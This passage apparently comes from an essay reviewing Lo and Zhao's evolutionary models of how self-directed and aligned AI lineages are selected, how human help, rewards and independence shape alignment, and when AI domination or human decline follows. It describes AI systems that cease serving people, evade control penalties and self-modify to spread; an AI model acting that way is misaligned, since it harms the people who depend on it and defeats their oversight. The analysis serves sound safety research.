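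Dilution occurs only if help for one instance leaves less for others. This is plausible for spare chips or engineers' time, but a software patch can repair any number of copies. Lo and Zhao assume help of this undiluted kind in another part of their analysis. But a patch that repairs every copy is hard to withhold from self-directed ones, so help that never runs out may be poorly targeted.

### Who pays for careful targeting

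A wild onion that sends more carbon to its better fungus gets the extra phosphorus itself. But when someone makes the effort to support only helpful AI systems, everyone may share the benefits, including people who made no effort. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and individuals tend to contribute too little to it.

Lo and Zhao model two kinds of people. Careful people check what AI systems do and mostly help aligned ones, at some disadvantage to themselves. Indiscriminate people help aligned and self-directed systems equally often. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, careful people always have slightly fewer descendants, and they eventually disappear. Help is then targeted less accurately at aligned systems, until selection no longer favours any alignment.

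The collapse begins well before the last careful person is gone. Suppose that careful people never make a mistake, AI cannot restore itself, and p and c are 0.02 and 0.10 as before:

| Careful people | Overall targeting accuracy | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 71% or fewer | 0.855 or lower | 0 |

Careful people might keep some of the benefit for themselves, for example if helpful AI systems served them first. Targeting can then spread, but only if enough people already do it. If fewer than 71% do, there is no aligned behaviour to benefit from, so being careful only puts people at a disadvantage. The share needed falls as AI becomes more important to people's lives, and in some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, targeting survived only if AI's influence grew quickly enough.

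In the model of Jäger and colleagues, hosts lost partner discrimination because the partner hardly mattered to them, but in this model people can lose it even when the partner matters a great deal, because others share the benefit.

Careful checking is an odd thing to model as inherited, since consumers can change their habits within months. Governments often pay for public goods with taxes, and a public inspectorate could test AI systems for everyone. This would remove much of the individual's reason to avoid the burden of checking. Lo and Zhao call for institutions of this kind but do not model them. Their result is stronger as an argument against relying on individual customers than as a prediction that societies cannot target their support.

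### When people need AI less

In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model how much people need AI. People who keep the ability to live and work without it have fewer children in normal times than people who rely on it completely, but those who rely on it have none when AI fails. Let c_H be the fraction by which independence reduces the number of children a person has in normal times, and p_H the probability of such a failure in a human generation. Natural selection then favours an independent share of p_H/c_H, up to a maximum of 1. This has the same form as the hedge term for AI, because independence is also insurance.

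Independent people can restrict AI systems that do not serve them. Lo and Zhao assume that the strongest penalty people can impose is proportional to the share who are independent. In their example, a fully independent population could halve the replication of self-directed AI, and serving people reduces an AI system's replication by 20%. More than 40% of people must therefore be independent before AI systems replicate more by serving them, even if people can perfectly identify the systems that do not.

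Suppose independence reduces fitness by 30% and there are 50 AI cycles in a human generation. If AI fails in 1% of cycles, the probability of at least one failure in a generation is about 39%, and selection favours full independence. If it fails in 0.2% of cycles, the probability is about 10%, and the independent share falls to 32%, which is too low. More reliable AI would thus weaken people's control over it.

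Lo and Zhao compare this with gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar competitive pressure, in which decision-makers who refuse to replace people with AI eventually lose their positions to those willing to do so. Lo and Zhao also find that penalties can favour AI systems that evade control rather than ones that benefit people.

In the model, when AI needs people less, selection favours AI that does less to benefit them. A decline in people's need for AI has the opposite effect, because they lose less by restricting it, which gives AI systems more reason to serve them.

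The appendix includes people's ability to impose penalties but not their motive for doing so. People who hardly use AI might see little reason to pay for inspecting it, much as wild onions in rich soil no longer clearly favoured their better fungus. Unlike the onions, though, they might still have a reason, because an AI system can harm people who do not use it.

The time scale is also doubtful. In the experiments on learning, some people did worse without AI after using it for only minutes, so a population could become dependent long before natural selection had any effect. The population could also retrain faster than natural selection would allow.

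### Rewards that still matter to an independent AI

In the model so far, people help AI only after shocks. Letting them also reward it in normal cycles, with data, hardware or money, changes the result more than anything else in the model.

B is the reward, as a share of what an instance normally produces. Aligned instances receive it with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so alignment earns an extra r × B on average. If r × B is at least c, aligned instances do no worse in normal cycles and better after shocks. Selection then favours full alignment, however well the lineage can restore itself.

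Smaller rewards strengthen the hedge, which becomes

p × (1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB).

The other two terms stay the same. With p at 0.02, c at 0.10 and targeting accuracy at 0.95, the aligned share is:

| Reward (B) | No self-restoration | A tenth of human capacity | Equal to human capacity | Ten times human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
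| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once B reaches about 0.11, the reward covers the cost and self-restoration makes no difference. An AI system that no longer needs people to rescue it may still serve them because they can give it something else that helps it spread. Alignment ends when everything valuable that people can grant selectively is gone, and the ability to recover from failures removes only one such thing.

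When these rewards just cover the lineage's 10% cost of providing the service, people give it resources equal to nearly 11% of its normal output. People benefit only if the service is worth more to them than those resources. Because the reward is a share of output, it has to grow as AI becomes more productive. Someone also has to pay for the reward and direct it accurately, which brings back the public good problem.

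The AI in this model also cannot take the reward by force, or outbid people for land and energy as AI can in Mohseni's model. People who own something valuable keep their influence only while their ownership is secure.

### Whether people survive

Even if selection favours some alignment, it may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao represent the growth rate of the human population in each generation as

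γ_H + Λ × (f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋).

Here γ_H is how fast the population would grow without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person.

If exposure can rise without limit, the population keeps growing only if f is above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share is one third, which is more than the 0.20 that selection favoured in the best case without rewards. A share of 0.20 would be enough only if the benefit were more than four times the harm.

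If alignment falls short, the outcome depends on how well AI can restore itself. If AI can grow faster than the human population without human help, that population eventually shrinks towards zero. This does not happen if AI cannot restore itself at all, provided that exposure is limited and people's capacity to help shrinks with their numbers. As the human population declines, each shock destroys more of the AI, and the population recovers. Complete dependence similarly kept an exploitative relationship from escalating in Grasso and colleagues' model of plants and fungi.

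Between these cases, chance can decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a growing human population could restore more AI, which made alignment more valuable. But the AI population was growing too, which made the remaining self-directed activity more harmful. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52% of them, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing afterward. Early shocks helped by slowing the growth of AI.

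Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values, with no rewards and no self-restoration, to see how demanding the required share is. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them. A reward of 0.20 raised the figure to 36%. The ranges were illustrative (nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate p, for example), so these percentages do not estimate the chance that people will survive.

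Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people are doing. Families often have fewer children as they become richer and better educated, so an AI that improved lives could lower the birth rate, and the model would count that as harm. The model assumes that the population would grow indefinitely without AI, although several countries' populations are already shrinking. It also assumes that the AI's self-directed activity is harmful. If the harm can never exceed γ_H, people survive even with no alignment, which is close to Barnett's view that an independent AI could leave people alone.

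These objections apply to the predictions of human extinction and to the part of the targeting argument that relies on careful people having fewer descendants. They do not affect the formula for the aligned share, the switch to self-restoration or the dilution of human help, because these do not depend on how human births respond to AI.

Chakraborty's population model tracks average human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict, each of which affects the others. Chakraborty ran it from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7% to a lasting arrangement with little benefit. The initial level of AI development had the most influence on the outcome, and high levels usually led to domination.

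The 52% and 52.5% figures are similar only by coincidence. Chakraborty varied the starting point and left out random shocks, while Lo and Zhao kept the starting point fixed and varied the shocks. More importantly, all AI in Chakraborty's simulations develops as one average system. An unhelpful lineage cannot outcompete a helpful one, and nobody leaves the work of governance to others. The simulations can therefore make coexistence look more secure than it would if they included either possibility.

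### Whether AI behaviour is inherited

Lo and Zhao assume that an AI lineage keeps the same tendencies from cycle to cycle and that the AI population changes only because some lineages grow faster than others. Real developers also retrain their models, and a company might drop a fast-growing model that harmed its reputation, or copy a rival's useful feature. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such selection by organisations could change the results.

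They also assume that instances in a lineage act independently, but copies of one model may behave much more alike. If all of them act the same way in each cycle, the lineage can no longer hedge by mixing aligned and unaligned instances, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With p at 0.02, c at 0.10 and no rewards, full alignment then requires targeting accuracy above about 99.4%, even if the lineage cannot restore itself. With perfect targeting, full alignment fails once self-restoration exceeds about 0.6% of human capacity.

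This selection can also be very slow. In simulations with 50 AI cycles per human generation, AI populations began with mostly aligned behaviour, under conditions that favoured an aligned share of only 0.20 to 0.48. The average share stayed at 0.87 or higher throughout the first human generation. Populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach the favoured share. Several of the main results assume that this adjustment is immediate.

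Real AI systems may adapt much faster than those in the model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed inheritance with two alternatives. In one, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the other, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, adaptation is faster when individuals pass on what they learn than under fixed inheritance, and faster still when they also test variants. AI agents can already modify their own code and keep the changes that score well, so a lineage might find a better way to restore itself within a few cycles.

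The target of the search depends on how the variants are judged. Lo and Zhao show that with the wrong target, meaning one that is bad for the lineage's own growth, more search only brings a lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, and natural selection may take a long time to correct it. If developers judged variants by how much they benefited people, and measured this accurately, search could therefore keep AI more aligned than natural selection would, perhaps for a long time. But search could end alignment much sooner than the simulations suggest if developers judged variants by how fast they spread.
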